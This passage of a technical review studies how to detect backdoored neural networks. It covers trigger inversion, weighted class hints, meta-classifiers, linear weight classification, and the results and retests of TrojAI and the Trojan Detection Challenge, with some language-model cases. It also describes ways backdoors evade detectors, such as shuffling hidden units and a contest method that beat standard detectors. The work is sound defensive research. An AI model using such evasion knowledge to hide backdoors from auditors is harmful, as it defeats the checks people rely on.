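Suppose the scores of clean classes are normally distributed and a backdoor raises the target's score by a fixed number of standard deviations. The thresholds are then 3.28 standard deviations for the full search and 2.12 for the limited one.

| Rise in the target's score | Power, 100 classes | Power, three classes | Hint must be right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 39% | 81% | 48% of the time |
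| 4 standard deviations | 76% | 97% | 79% of the time |
| 5 standard deviations | 96% | 99.8% | 96% of the time |

When a backdoor is easy to detect, a full search finds nearly every target, so a hint about the likely target classes must almost always be right to do better. When the backdoor is harder to detect, a hint that is right half the time is enough.

This assumes that the auditor has time for a full search. In the TrojAI contest, Neural Cleanse exceeded the time limit in all four rounds that Shen and colleagues report. Because an unfinished search detects nothing, even a poor hint about which classes to search first would be an improvement.

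The auditor must also be able to judge the hinted classes without testing the others, which rules out outlier tests such as the one in Neural Cleanse. Expected transferability works because its threshold is always one half. With a fixed threshold, a hint reduces the time needed and the number of false alarms, but it doesn't make the test more likely to detect a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* also switches to a fixed threshold when there are too few classes to fit a distribution.

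### Sharing out the false alarms

Instead of ignoring the other 97 classes, the auditor can test them more strictly. Geneticists have a similar problem when they test up to a million genetic markers for a link with a disease and already suspect some regions of the genome. Roeder and Wasserman (2009), in *Genome-Wide Significance Levels and Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, review a method that gives likelier candidates a larger share of the allowed false alarms. Applied to m classes, it flags class j if

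p_j ≤ α × w_j / m

where p_j is the chance that a clean class would score at least as high as class j did. The auditor chooses the weights w_j, which must not be negative and must average one.

Wasserman and Roeder (2006), in *Weighted Hypothesis Testing*, prove that this keeps the overall false alarm rate at or below α. A clean class j causes a false alarm with probability α × w_j / m. The chance of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of these probabilities, and the sum over all m classes is α when the weights average one. The proof doesn't require the tests to be independent.

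In the invented example, the auditor could give half of the 5% to the three hinted classes and half to the other 97. Each hinted class then has a false alarm rate of 0.83%, and each of the others 0.026%. If the backdoor raises the target's score by four standard deviations, this weighted search finds 95% of the targets when the hint is right and 70% when it is wrong. A search with equal shares would find 76% either way. The weighted search therefore beats equal shares if the hint is right more than about a quarter of the time, whereas searching only the hinted classes beats them only if the hint is right more than 79% of the time. Roeder and Wasserman find more generally that a few large weights add a lot of power when they are right and lose little when they are wrong.

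The guarantee requires that any data used to set the weights be unrelated to the test scores of clean classes. Weights based on a guess about the attacker's motive usually meet this condition. Weights based on K-Arm's pre-screening may not, because a class with high logits on clean images may also need only a small mask, even without a backdoor.

The p-values must also be accurate far out in the tail. The maximum-margin test flagged too many clean CIFAR-10 models even at a nominal 5%, so an auditor should not expect it to keep the false-positive rate to 0.026% for a single class.

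### What a named target class makes possible

If a detector identifies the right target class, the owner can keep using the model and check only the images the model assigns to that class. In *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2021) do this with the trigger the detector reconstructed. They add it to clean images of every other class and record the values the network computes just before its last layer. They fit a probability distribution to these values for each class, and another to the values for clean images of the target class.

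When the network assigns a new image to the target class, the program finds the distribution that fits the image best. If that distribution belongs to the target class, the program accepts the classification. Otherwise, it flags the image as containing a trigger and labels it with the best-fitting class. The reconstructed trigger can look different from the real one, as long as both activate similar neurons.

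Li and colleagues tested this on six backdoored CIFAR-10 models, using 100 clean images per class to fit the distributions. The program caught between 94.5% and 99.97% of the images with triggers. It raised no false alarms on the 900 clean images of the target class, though the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. It was less reliable at naming the true class, which it got right 63 to 89% of the time. All six models had the same target class, which the detector had already identified correctly.

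Knowing the target class also helps an owner remove poison from the training data. Dey and Islam tested SPECTRE, a method that looks for poisoned examples in the values a trained network computes for them. On dog→cat, SPECTRE had to delete half of every class, including nearly 24,000 correctly labelled images, to catch 85% of the false labels. Given the target class, it caught 83% and deleted only 1,739 correctly labelled images. If the owner had the wrong target class, they would delete good images from that class, and a program that checks incoming images would monitor it while the network assigned the attacker's images to another class.

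## Linear weight classification: learning from labelled models

K-Arm, expected transferability and the maximum-margin test all rely on an assumption about what a backdoor does to a network, for example that it makes one class unusually easy to reach. An auditor who has many labelled models can instead train a meta-classifier, which takes a whole network as input and classifies it as "clean" or "poisoned". Yu and colleagues used about a thousand labelled models to choose DFBScanner's indicators and thresholds, but a meta-classifier learns its entire rule from such models.

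### Learned test pictures

A meta-classifier needs each network represented as a list of numbers. Early versions used the network's outputs on a few test images. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) fed the same images to every network and joined each network's logits into one list, so ten images and ten classes gave 100 numbers. A simple classifier learned to distinguish the lists of poisoned networks from those of clean ones. Training adjusted the images' pixels along with the classifier so that poisoned and clean networks gave different outputs. Random-noise images also worked for networks that classify handwritten digits, but they were unreliable for traffic signs and TinyImageNet.

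The researchers trained 1,800 networks on handwritten digits and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, half of them poisoned, and similar collections on traffic signs and TinyImageNet. The AUC was close to 1 on digits and CIFAR-10, 0.96 on traffic signs and 0.94 on TinyImageNet. The test networks had different triggers from the training networks, but all 20 triggers were small square patches, so the results are weak evidence about whether the method detects filter or warp triggers.

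An auditor rarely receives hundreds of labelled models for the task at hand, so in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) had the auditor train them. These "shadow models" can be much less accurate than the audited model, and the auditor needs only about 2% as much data as the model's supplier used. Since the attacker's trigger is unknown, the auditor draws the attack settings for each poisoned shadow model at random from a broad range. With ten learned queries per model, the average AUC was 0.97 across image, speech, text and tabular tasks. Like the litmus patterns, this method needs only the audited model's outputs.

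### From millions of weights to a thousand

Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, gave the meta-classifier the weights themselves. They first tested whether poisoned networks have larger weights, which might be expected because a poisoned network has to react strongly to a small trigger. In TrojAI's Round 11, the average size of the weights separated poisoned from clean image classifiers no better than guessing. A more flexible classifier that received the size of each layer's weights separately got 64% of models right, so the weights do contain information about poisoning.

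The detector uses each weight as a feature, except in layers whose size varies between models, such as the last layer when the number of classes differs. It compares weights position by position, so it needs labelled models with the same architecture as the audited one.

The first step is to make the models' parameters comparable. A network stores its parameters in blocks called tensors, for example all the weights of one layer. If every model started from the same pre-trained network, the program subtracts that network's tensors, which leaves only what later training changed. It also divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Suppose training changed two weights by 0.02 and −0.01 in one model and by 0.04 and −0.02 in another. After subtraction and division, the two models look the same because their changes differed only in scale. Subtraction alone would not affect whether a linear boundary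 can separate the models, because it shifts them all by the same amount. But without subtraction, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 in Round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 in Round 15.

Next, the program reduces the number of weights, which can run to hundreds of millions. It trains a small detector on each tensor separately, checks it on held-out models and keeps the 25 tensors that do best. Without this step, a tensor with 20 million weights could crowd out one with 64, even if the 64 were more informative. Within the chosen tensors, the program measures how well each single weight would rank the models and keeps the 1,000 weights with the highest

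|AUC − 0.5|

A weight that is usually higher in poisoned models might have an AUC of 0.9, and one that is usually lower might have an AUC of 0.1. The two weights are equally useful, because the final step can count the second one negatively.

That final step is logistic regression, which turns the list x of selected weights into a probability that the model is poisoned:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

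Here w holds one coefficient for each selected weight, w · x is the sum of the selected weights, each multiplied by its coefficient, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled models, with a penalty that discourages large coefficients. Huster and colleagues set the strength of the penalty by holding out a random 10% of the models 30 times and choosing the value that did best on the held-out models.

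The method generally needs about 50 labelled models, partly because smaller samples produce more chance matches. With five poisoned and five clean models, a weight unrelated to poisoning has a 1 in 126 chance of separating them perfectly. Among ten million such weights, about 79,000 would do so, and the program could not distinguish them from the informative ones. With 25 models of each kind, chance almost never produces perfect separation. Only about 1,000 of the ten million unrelated weights would have AUCs above about 0.82 or below 0.18, so a weight strongly linked to poisoning would stand out.

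Fifty labelled models do not guarantee an accurate detector. Round 9 combined three text tasks with three architectures, which left about 23 labelled models for each detector, and many detectors did poorly. Huster and colleagues then added the test models that NIST had since released, raising the number to about 93 per detector, but the average AUC on the holdout models was still only 0.77.

### Why the order of hidden units matters

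Comparing weights position by position assumes that a given position means the same thing in every model. A tiny network shows how this can fail. It has one input x and two hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The output adds the two values with weights of 3 and 5:

output = 3 × max(0, 2x) + 5 × max(0, −x)

For x = 4, the hidden values are 8 and 0, and the output is 24. Now swap the two hidden units, each with its output weight:

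output = 5 × max(0, −x) + 3 × max(0, 2x)

The output is the same for every x, but the first layer's weights are now (−1, 2) instead of (2, −1). Training from random starting weights can produce either order. A layer with 64 hidden units has about 10⁸⁹ possible orders, all of which give the same function.

Suppose planting a backdoor raises the weight of 2 to 6, and the two orders are equally common. The first position then holds 2 or −1 in clean models and 6 or −1 in poisoned ones. Ranking models by the weight in either position gives an AUC of only 0.625. If the program first sorts each tensor from smallest to largest, the last position holds 2 in every clean model and 6 in every poisoned one, so ranking by that position gives an AUC of 1.

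Sorting discards the information about which weights belong together. The sorted lists (−1, 2) and (3, 5) also fit a network that multiplies max(0, 2x) by 5, and its output for x = 4 is 40. After sorting, the detector can use only the distribution of weights within each tensor, such as the value of the largest weight. Huster and colleagues tried several ways of keeping more information, including aligning the models with one another first, but none was reliably better than sorting.

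Models adapted from the same pre-trained network usually don't need sorting, because their hidden units tend to stay in the original order. But Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker could easily shuffle a finished network's hidden units. This wouldn't change the network's outputs, but it would disrupt a detector that relies on the units' order.

### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (2023) built a large collection of models with different random starting weights for the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest at the 2022 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and describe it in *The Trojan Detection Challenge*. The four tasks were classifying handwritten digits, German traffic signs, the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and those of CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The triggers were patches of random pixels or random patterns blended into the whole picture,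 and they worked on every source class.

The organisers designed these backdoors to be harder to find than the usual ones. They planted each backdoor by further training a clean network, with penalties that kept the result similar to clean networks. They also trained the network to ignore patterns that merely resembled the trigger.

The contest had three main tasks for defenders. For detection, the organisers trained 3,000 networks, half of them poisoned, and published the labels for a third of the 3,000. The other two tasks were to predict the target class and to reconstruct the position and shape of a patch trigger. Each used another 2,000 networks, all poisoned. The table compares the best entries with two older methods on the test models.

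| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse | Meta neural analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUC | 0.9998 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% | 28.6% |
| Trigger reconstruction | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

Random guessing would find the target class about 6% of the time, so even the older methods gave a useful hint about the class. But entrants knew that every model in this task was poisoned, which an auditor would not know. Overlap is the number of pixels in both the real and the predicted patch, divided by the number in either. Two 5 by 5 pixel squares offset by two pixels in each direction share 9 of 41 pixels, or 22%. The best entry's average of 28.4% therefore means it often found roughly the right place but not the exact patch.

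Exness, the team that won the detection task, computed simple statistics of each layer's parameters and trained simple models on them. This worked well on three of the four kinds of network. Mazeika and colleagues found this surprising, since a network has far more parameters than a picture has pixels, and concluded that it may be hard to plant a backdoor without leaving a large mark on the weights. But learning from examples was easier in the contest than it would be in an audit, because the organisers made the training and test models in the same way. Most winning teams also used a different method for each dataset or architecture. In a separate track, entrants built backdoors meant to evade detection, but other teams' new detectors still found them.

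### What sorting changes

Huster and colleagues later tested their method on the contest's 1,000 labelled detection models, 250 for each task, holding out 10% at a time. They repeated the test on models from Round 11 of TrojAI, which had started from shared pre-trained networks.

| Models | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge: handwritten digits | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Challenge: CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
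| Challenge: CIFAR-100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Challenge: traffic signs | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Round 11: MobileNet | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Round 11: ResNet | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Round 11: vision transformer | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting made the detector work on three of the challenge's four tasks and made it worse on Round 11, as expected from the argument about hidden units. Two other results fit that argument less well, and Huster and colleagues explain neither. The detector needed no sorting on CIFAR-100, although those models also had random starting weights. On TrojAI's secret test models for Round 11, the sorted and unsorted versions both had an AUC of 0.99. An auditor who doesn't know how a model was trained could try both versions on labelled models of the same kind.

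They also tested whether the detector can recognise a trigger absent from its training data. They trained 400 networks from scratch on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Some had a checkerboard trigger, which changes a picture little in total, and others had a watermark, which changes no pixel by much. Both triggers worked every time. They trained the detector on clean models and models with one trigger, then tested whether it could separate other clean models from models with the other trigger.

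| Network | Trigger in training | Trigger in test | AUC without sorting | AUC with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Convolutional | Watermark | Checkerboard | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| Fully connected | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Convolutional | Checkerboard | Watermark | 0.47 | 0.99 |

With sorting, the detector had clearly learned something that the two kinds of poisoned model share. But the dataset, architecture and training procedure stayed the same, and only the trigger changed. An unfamiliar model from a supplier may differ in all of these at once.

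### From 0.99 to 0.52

TrojAI's later rounds tested the detector on more varied models. Huster and colleagues used the same method throughout, while most rival teams tailored theirs to each round. The table shows how their main version, which does not sort, performed on the secret test models, and gives the average number of labelled models per architecture.

| Round | Models | Labelled models per architecture | AUC | Cross-entropy | Best rival's AUC | Best rival's cross-entropy |
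|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detectors | 72 | 0.96 | 0.26 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 11 | Image classifiers | 96 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 0.29 |
| 13 | Object detectors | 40 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.28 |
| 14 | Game-playing agents | 119 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 15 | Text question answering | 40 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.34 |
| 16 | Game-playing agents | 111 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.06 |

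The method outperformed every other approach on image classifiers in Round 11 but did little better than chance in Round 13, where all seven versions that Huster and colleagues tried had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.56. A shortage of labelled models is unlikely to be the main reason, because Round 15 had just as few per architecture and the AUC there was 0.97.

Huster and colleagues attribute the failure to differences between the training and test models, which had different triggers and came from different distributions. NIST's *object-detection-feb2023* describes the varied models in Round 13, all of them object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. Some worked on aerial photographs and others on invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The street scenes came from real cities and from the video game Grand Theft Auto V, but NIST mentions only the real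 cities in its summary of the published training models. The game scenes may therefore have been new to backdoor detectors trained on those models.

A trigger could make the model mislabel a box, delete it, move it or add a new one. Some triggers worked only with the right colour, texture, shape or position. NIST also put triggers into the training pictures of some clean models without changing the labels, so that the triggers had no effect. A detector that had learned to recognise the side effects of training on triggers could have mistaken those models for poisoned ones.

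Weight analysis had some success in Round 13. Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.75 for a team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), which computed many statistics of each layer and used more flexible classifiers. The best detector, ODSCAN, used trigger inversion and had an AUC of 0.93. Like K-Arm, it first picks out a few likely pairs of source and target class. It then searches for polygonal triggers. Because ODSCAN looks for a change that alters the model's output, it depends less on how closely the audited model resembles earlier ones.

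Newer detectors that learn from weights have shown the same weakness. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) applied logistic regression to small add-ons for language models. Its AUCs were at least 0.998 on the attack used in training, but between 0.60 and 0.996 on other attacks.

### Worse than answering 0.5

The main version's cross-entropy in Round 13 was 1.14, much worse than the 0.69 of a detector that gives every model a probability of 0.5. A detector that always gave the correct label a probability of 0.32 would also score 1.14. With an AUC of 0.52, the main version barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, yet it gave many models confident scores. A version without reference subtraction ranked the models about as badly, with an AUC of 0.55, but its cross-entropy was 0.71 because it was less confident.

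In round 16, however, the detector usually ranked poisoned models above clean ones, with an AUC of 0.89, but it was badly calibrated. Its cross-entropy of 0.69 was no better than giving every model a 50% chance of being poisoned. The same was true of TrojAI's early detectors, which ranked models well but were badly calibrated.

Recalibration could therefore make the Round 16 detector useful, but not the Round 13 detector. It requires labelled models similar to the audited one. An auditor who tests only on models like those used in training would see good scores for both detectors and would not know that their probabilities are unreliable on other models.

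### Weight analysis and trigger inversion as models grew

Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on small models when the auditor has reference models to learn from. Trigger inversion takes more computation but did better as the models grew. Both methods reached an AUC of 0.96 in Round 10. On the image classifiers of Round 11, linear weight classification reached 0.99, compared with 0.86 for the best trigger inversion result they list. Trigger inversion did clearly better in Round 13, and two teams used it to reach an AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024.

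Their explanation is spare capacity. A large network with a simple task hardly needs many of its weights, so training can spread a backdoor over them in changes too small to notice. A small network needs most of its weights for its normal task, so a backdoor requires larger changes to individual weights. ICSI's researchers kept the dataset and the type of trigger fixed and found that their detector became less accurate as the models grew. They warn that other things changed too. Larger models give the detector more features, so it needs more labelled examples, and some architectures may show the marks of a backdoor more clearly than others.

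The comparison across rounds has a similar problem, because the later rounds also came with fewer labelled models, and a method that needs about 50 would struggle without them at any model size. On the other hand, the testers made all the language models by adapting pre-trained ones, which should have helped weight analysis. Factors other than size also matter. ICSI's detector had AUCs of 0.99 in two malware rounds and 0.72 in a third.

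Most of the computation in weight analysis goes into training the labelled models. Once the detector exists, checking another model is usually quick. Reese and colleagues list seven rounds for ICSI's detector, and in six of them it processed all the test models in 50 minutes or less. In Round 13 it needed 34 hours because it computed many more features. Trigger inversion has to run a new search for every model, but it can produce a trigger that the auditor can test on other pictures. Weight analysis gives only a probability, and linear weight classification does not identify a target class.

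One of TrojAI's teams therefore suggests screening models by their weights and running trigger inversion only on the suspicious ones. If inversion takes ten minutes per model, searching 1,000 models takes about a week, while searching the 100 most suspicious takes about 17 hours. Inversion can clear models that the screening wrongly flagged, but it is never run on the poisoned models that the screening missed.

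## Retests: detectors outside the benchmark they were built for

Linear weight classification had an AUC of 0.99 in one TrojAI round and 0.52 in another, where the test models differed from the training models. Reese and colleagues call it overfitting when a detector has memorised particular models and does worse on others made the same way. They call it over-specialisation when a detector relies on how the models were made and does worse on models made differently. TrojAI's testers looked for both problems in the detectors that teams had submitted for image classifiers in Rounds 2, 3 and 4.

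### Detectors from one round on models from another

The testers ran each round's detectors on the models from all three rounds and compared the cross-entropies to check for over-specialisation. Many detectors did poorly even on their own round. The table gives the results for three teams that did better.

| Team | Round 2 detectors | Round 3 detectors | Round 4 detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspecta-PurdueRutgers | Good on 2, slight success on 3, poor on 4 | Good on 3, several also good on 2, none good on 4 | Good on 4, some also good on 2 and fair on 3 |
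| TrinitySRITrojAI | Good on 2, slight success on 3 and 4 | Fairly good on 3, slight success on 2 and 4 | Good on 4, not on 2 or 3 |
| ARM-UCSD | – | Good on 3, poor on 2 and 4 | – |

Reese and colleagues count the progress of Perspecta-PurdueRutgers as a success for the programme because the team's later detectors did well on more rounds. However, NIST released each round's test models after the round closed, so a team working on Round 4 could practise on models from Rounds 2 and 3. Rounds later than the one a detector was built for are a stricter test, because nobody had seen their models when the detector was written. None of the three teams had a detector that did well on a later round.

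ARM-UCSD's Round 3 detectors had poor cross-entropy on Round 2 models, even though NIST's only change to the design for Round 3 was adversarial training. An auditor often won't know whether a supplier used adversarial training. Cross-entropy also penalises bad calibration, so some of these detectors may still have ranked the models well.

### Training, test and holdout scores

To check for overfitting, the testers ran Round 4 detectors on that round's training, test and holdout models. The first detector from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers did poorly on all three sets. The next three did very well on the training models but poorly on the other two sets, a clear sign of overfitting. The team's fifth detector, the first to beat the round's threshold, did worse on the training models but better on the test and holdout models. The last detector from TrinitySRITrojAI showed the same trade-off.

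Training scores were often better than test scores, but test scores were not notably better than holdout scores. Teams had therefore not learned much about the secret test models from their repeated submissions. The comparison across rounds shows that many detectors were still over-specialised.

Teams also tuned their probabilities to the scoring rule. In Round 12, which used malware detectors for PDF files, one team submitted a detector that could output only 0 or 0.92. It had the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, and an AUC of 0.958. If half of the 120 test models were poisoned, these figures fit a detector that gave 0.92 to all 60 poisoned models and 5 clean ones, and 0 to the rest. Under the cross-entropy formula, giving 0 to even one poisoned model would have made the loss infinite. Another detector from the same team, with more varied outputs, ranked the models better, with an AUC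 of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244.

### Which settings make a detector fail

The testers also studied which properties of a model make detectors go wrong. For each detector that had done reasonably well, usually with an AUC of at least 0.85, they trained a decision tree (a series of yes-or-no questions about a model's settings) to predict whether the detector would classify that model correctly. They then measured how much each setting shifted the prediction.

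Across the rounds, familiar architectures and datasets usually made little difference. Training settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data mattered more. But the two image-classifier rounds that the testers analysed in this way, Rounds 4 and 11, often pointed in different directions:

| Property of the model | Round 4 | Round 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Less accurate models were harder | More accurate models were harder |
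| Rain and fog in the pictures | Low probabilities were harder | High probabilities were harder |
| Number of classes | The two teams differed | 76% correct below 15 classes, 87% above |
| Architecture | Shifted accuracy by about half a point | Small effect overall, large for some teams |

Accuracy varied widely between teams, which the averages don't show. In Round 11, detectors from the team Perspecta-IUB classified 95% of ResNet-50 models correctly but only 67% of MobileNet models. Accuracy on poisoned models also fell by more than 20% when none of the triggers was a filter, although many trigger inversion methods have difficulty with filters. Reese and colleagues suggest that filters may be easier to detect because they change the whole image rather than a small part of it.

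These patterns are tentative. The settings studied in Round 4 allow about 900 million combinations, and the testers had about 300 models. They had not controlled some settings, such as rain and fog in Round 4. The final report also contradicts itself on one Round 4 result. Its discussion describes backdoors as harder to find when more of the training images are poisoned, but its summary of the round describes them as harder to find when fewer are. The testers tried running the older detectors on Round 11 models, which would have helped explain the differences between rounds, but the detectors could not load the newer models because PyTorch had changed.

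A detector's designers choose its settings using the models they have. The testers varied the six training settings of a detector that ICSI had built for Round 10, one at a time. They tried 128 values of each setting, retraining the detector every time and running it on 119 models. The error rate was 1% when they varied the minimum number of examples in each leaf of its decision trees, 10% when they varied the learning rate, and 21% when they varied the number of features each tree could use. A detector from Perspecta-PurdueRutgers was steadier, with an error rate of 7 to 9% whichever of its five settings they varied. An auditor who retrains a detector for a new kind of model has to choose these settings again, and needs labelled models of that kind to choose them well.

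### A new kind of backdoor in the 2022 challenge

The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022 ended with a retest. In one track, entrants had planted backdoors in networks that classify handwritten digits and tried to hide them from a set of standard detectors. The best standard detector had an AUC of 0.94 on ordinary backdoors but only 0.53 on those from the team NJUST. Mazeika and colleagues then used NJUST's method to make a new collection of 1,000 networks, half of them poisoned.

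The organisers of the Trojan Detection Challenge provided no training data for this final round and expected entrants to use their existing detectors unmodified, according to the rules on the challenge's *Tracks* page. One of them explained in a forum post, *Final Round Dataset* (mmazeika, 2022), that this would show how much a change in the models affects detectors. The triggers and target classes followed the same distribution as before, and the main change was the method of planting the backdoor.

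The new detectors passed this retest, with an AUC of 1.00 for the two best entries and 0.997 for the third, from Exness. Neural Cleanse had 0.60 and meta neural analysis 0.50. A detector can therefore work against an attack designed to evade older detectors. But the retest changed little besides the attack, and the entrants already had labelled digit networks from the earlier round. They also downloaded the new networks and ran the detectors themselves, so the organisers had less control than NIST had in TrojAI.

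### What 183 papers tested

Most published defences have been tested on less variety than TrojAI's detectors. In their review of 183 papers, Abad and colleagues found that more than 73% of defences had been tried on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet. In their conclusion, they make the stronger claim that 73% used only the two easier datasets. The networks were usually ResNets, and none of the five most common test attacks was newer than 2021. They warn that defences may be overfitted to these few datasets, networks and attacks.

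About 58% of the defence papers considered an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and tries to get round it. The share was about 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. A detector's good score against attackers who don't know how it works is weak evidence that it will catch attackers who do.

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences in more than 3,000 experiments, which took over 170 days of computing. Most of these defences remove backdoors or clean the training data. Defences that did well on easy data often did not do well on harder data. PDB, one of the best on handwritten digits, did not finish on ImageNet-1K within ten hours. They used each defence's default settings, which they admit probably made some perform worse than they could have. But an auditor without labelled models may have to use the defaults too.

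A smaller experiment tested three detectors that check trained models for backdoors: Neural Cleanse, UNICORN and BAN, which adds noise to a network's neurons. For each setting, the researchers poisoned ten models and counted how many each detector identified. The table describes the five attacks and gives the range, across four architectures, of their average success rates with no defence.

| Attack | Trigger | Success on handwritten digits | Success on CIFAR-100 |
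|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Patch | 100% | 97–99% |
| Blended | Transparent overlay | 100% | 37–99% |
| WaNet | Warp | 54–100% | 34–48% |
| AdvDoor | Perturbation that fools many pictures | 3–6% | 96–100% |
| Narcissus | Clean-label, varies between pictures | Below 1% | 47–84% |

The detectors found successful BadNets and AdvDoor attacks across different architectures but missed successful Narcissus attacks. AdvDoor and Narcissus hardly worked on handwritten digits, so a detector that classified those models as clean had not missed an effective backdoor. Detection was slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other architectures. UNICORN could not process the greyscale digit images without changes, so it was tested only on CIFAR-100.

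A detector that catches one clean-label attack may miss another. AEVA caught most clean-label backdoors in its own tests, but none of these three detectors was reliable against Narcissus. The experiment also could not measure false alarms, because all ten models in each setting were poisoned and a detector that flagged every model would have scored perfectly.

### How collections choose the target class

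A detector can also be too specialised in which classes it checks. If the makers of a collection favour certain target classes, a detector that checks those classes first will do well on that collection, even if real attackers choose differently. Anyone interpreting the results therefore needs to know how the targets were chosen and what contestants could learn about them.

| Collection | Choice of target class | Information published with the training models |
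|---|---|---|
| TrojAI Round 1 | One of five classes, method not stated | Which models are poisoned |
| TrojAI Round 2 | Any of the model's classes, method not stated | Also the target class and trigger |
| TrojAI Round 3 | As in Round 2 | Also sample pictures with the trigger |
| 2022 challenge, target-class task | Random | Target classes of 500 poisoned networks |

In Round 1, NIST did not list the target class among the factors it controlled or recorded. In Rounds 2 and 3, it deliberately varied the number of classes but only recorded each model's target class. In the 2022 challenge, the organisers kept the test networks' target classes secret and drew every target at random, so favouring a fixed class would not have helped.

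A count of past targets can mislead even when the targets are random. Round 2 models had between 5 and 25 classes. If NIST drew each target evenly from the model's own classes, class 1 would be the target in about 8% of poisoned models and class 25 in about 0.2%, because few models have a class 25. The two classes would be equally likely targets in a model with 25 classes, but a detector's designer who saw only the overall count might wrongly conclude that attackers prefer low numbers.

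Smaller collections can be much less varied. All six backdoored models that Li and colleagues used had the same target class, which would matter in a test of how well a detector finds the target.

### A detector that checks only class 0

Suppose every poisoned model in a collection of ten-class models has class 0 as its target. A detector that checks only class 0 finds 95% of the poisoned models and falsely flags 5% of the clean ones. Now someone makes a new collection in the same way but spreads the targets evenly over the ten classes. The detector still finds 95% of the models that target class 0, which are now a tenth of the total. It flags the others only by accident, 5% of the time. In total it flags

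0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 5% = 14%

of the poisoned models. Nothing about the backdoors has changed except the target class.

A secret test set would not reveal the problem if its models also targeted class 0. The detector would do equally well on the training, test and holdout sets, just like one that had not overfitted. It could even beat a detector that works equally well for any target class. Suppose the scores of clean classes are independent and normally distributed, and a backdoor raises the target's score by the 3.3 standard deviations needed for the 95% above. A detector that checks all ten classes needs a stricter threshold for each class to keep its overall false alarm rate at 5%. It would then flag 78% of the poisoned models in the original collection, while the detector that checks only class 0 would flag 95%.

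### Four checks on a class hint

The simplest check is to rerun the detector without the hint, treating every class as equally likely to be the target and keeping the overall false alarm rate the same. In the example, this lowers the detection rate from 95% to 78%, so 17 percentage points of the original rate came from knowing the target class. Anyone who publishes results obtained with a hint should report both rates.

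Another check is to shuffle the hint. The tester can swap hints between models if each has its own, but here every model has the same hint, so the tester should instead replace it with a random class for each model. The detection rate then falls to 14%. This shows how much the detector depends on the hint, but not whether the hint is overfitted, because replacing a hint that was right about real attackers would also lower the detection rate.

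A better way to test whether a detector depends on a particular target class is to build it on models with some target classes and score it on models with others. For example, a detector built on models that target class 0 might flag only 5% of models that target classes 1 to 9, no higher than its rate on clean models. This test also works on detectors that were never explicitly told the target class. A meta-classifier trained only on models that target class 0 might learn to look for unusual weights for that class, and it would then fail on other targets.

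| Test | Checks class 0 only | Checks all ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| Every target is class 0 | 95% | 78% |
| The hint is a random class | 14% | – |
| Targets are spread over all ten classes | 14% | 78% |
| Targets are classes 1 to 9 | 5% | 78% |

Testers can sometimes spread the targets across different class numbers without training new models. The order of a network's classes is arbitrary, so they can reorder the weights and biases of the last layer and renumber the classes to match. The network makes the same decisions, but its target has a different number. This exposes a detector that relies on the class number, but not one that relies on the class's meaning, such as "speed limit", because the meaning moves with the class. To test for that, they need models whose targets have different meanings.

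Finally, the tester should fix the hint before scoring, including the number of hinted classes and the weight given to each. In a small collection, some class will often be a common target by chance. If ten poisoned models have targets drawn at random from ten classes, the chance that some class is the target of at least three of them is about 60%. A researcher who picks that class after seeing the answers will find about 32% of the poisoned models with the detector above, compared with an expected 14% for a class chosen beforehand. Limiting submissions helps because it leaves entrants fewer chances to try different hints. The Trojan Detection Challenge allowed five submissions in total on the test set of its detection track.

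### When attackers have favourites

It is fair to object to using only random targets, because real attackers have preferences too. Someone who wants to get malware past a classifier needs it to output "harmless", so a collection with random targets would understate the value of a good hint. But a hint's success on a collection is not evidence that it also matches the choices of real attackers.

The best evidence would be a record of the targets in real attacks, but Reese and colleagues know of no hidden triggers in the wild. Independent teams could instead receive a realistic goal, such as making a car ignore a stop sign, and choose the target class themselves. The auditor would write down the hint beforehand without showing it to the teams.

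Suppose the hint includes the target in 12 of 20 such attacks. The Wilson interval for its true success rate is then 39% to 78%. In the earlier example with 100 classes and a rise of four standard deviations, searching only the hinted classes required a hint that is right more than 79% of the time, so these 20 attacks would not justify it. Giving the hinted classes half of the allowed false alarms required a success rate of only about 25%. The whole interval is above that, so the attacks would justify this split.

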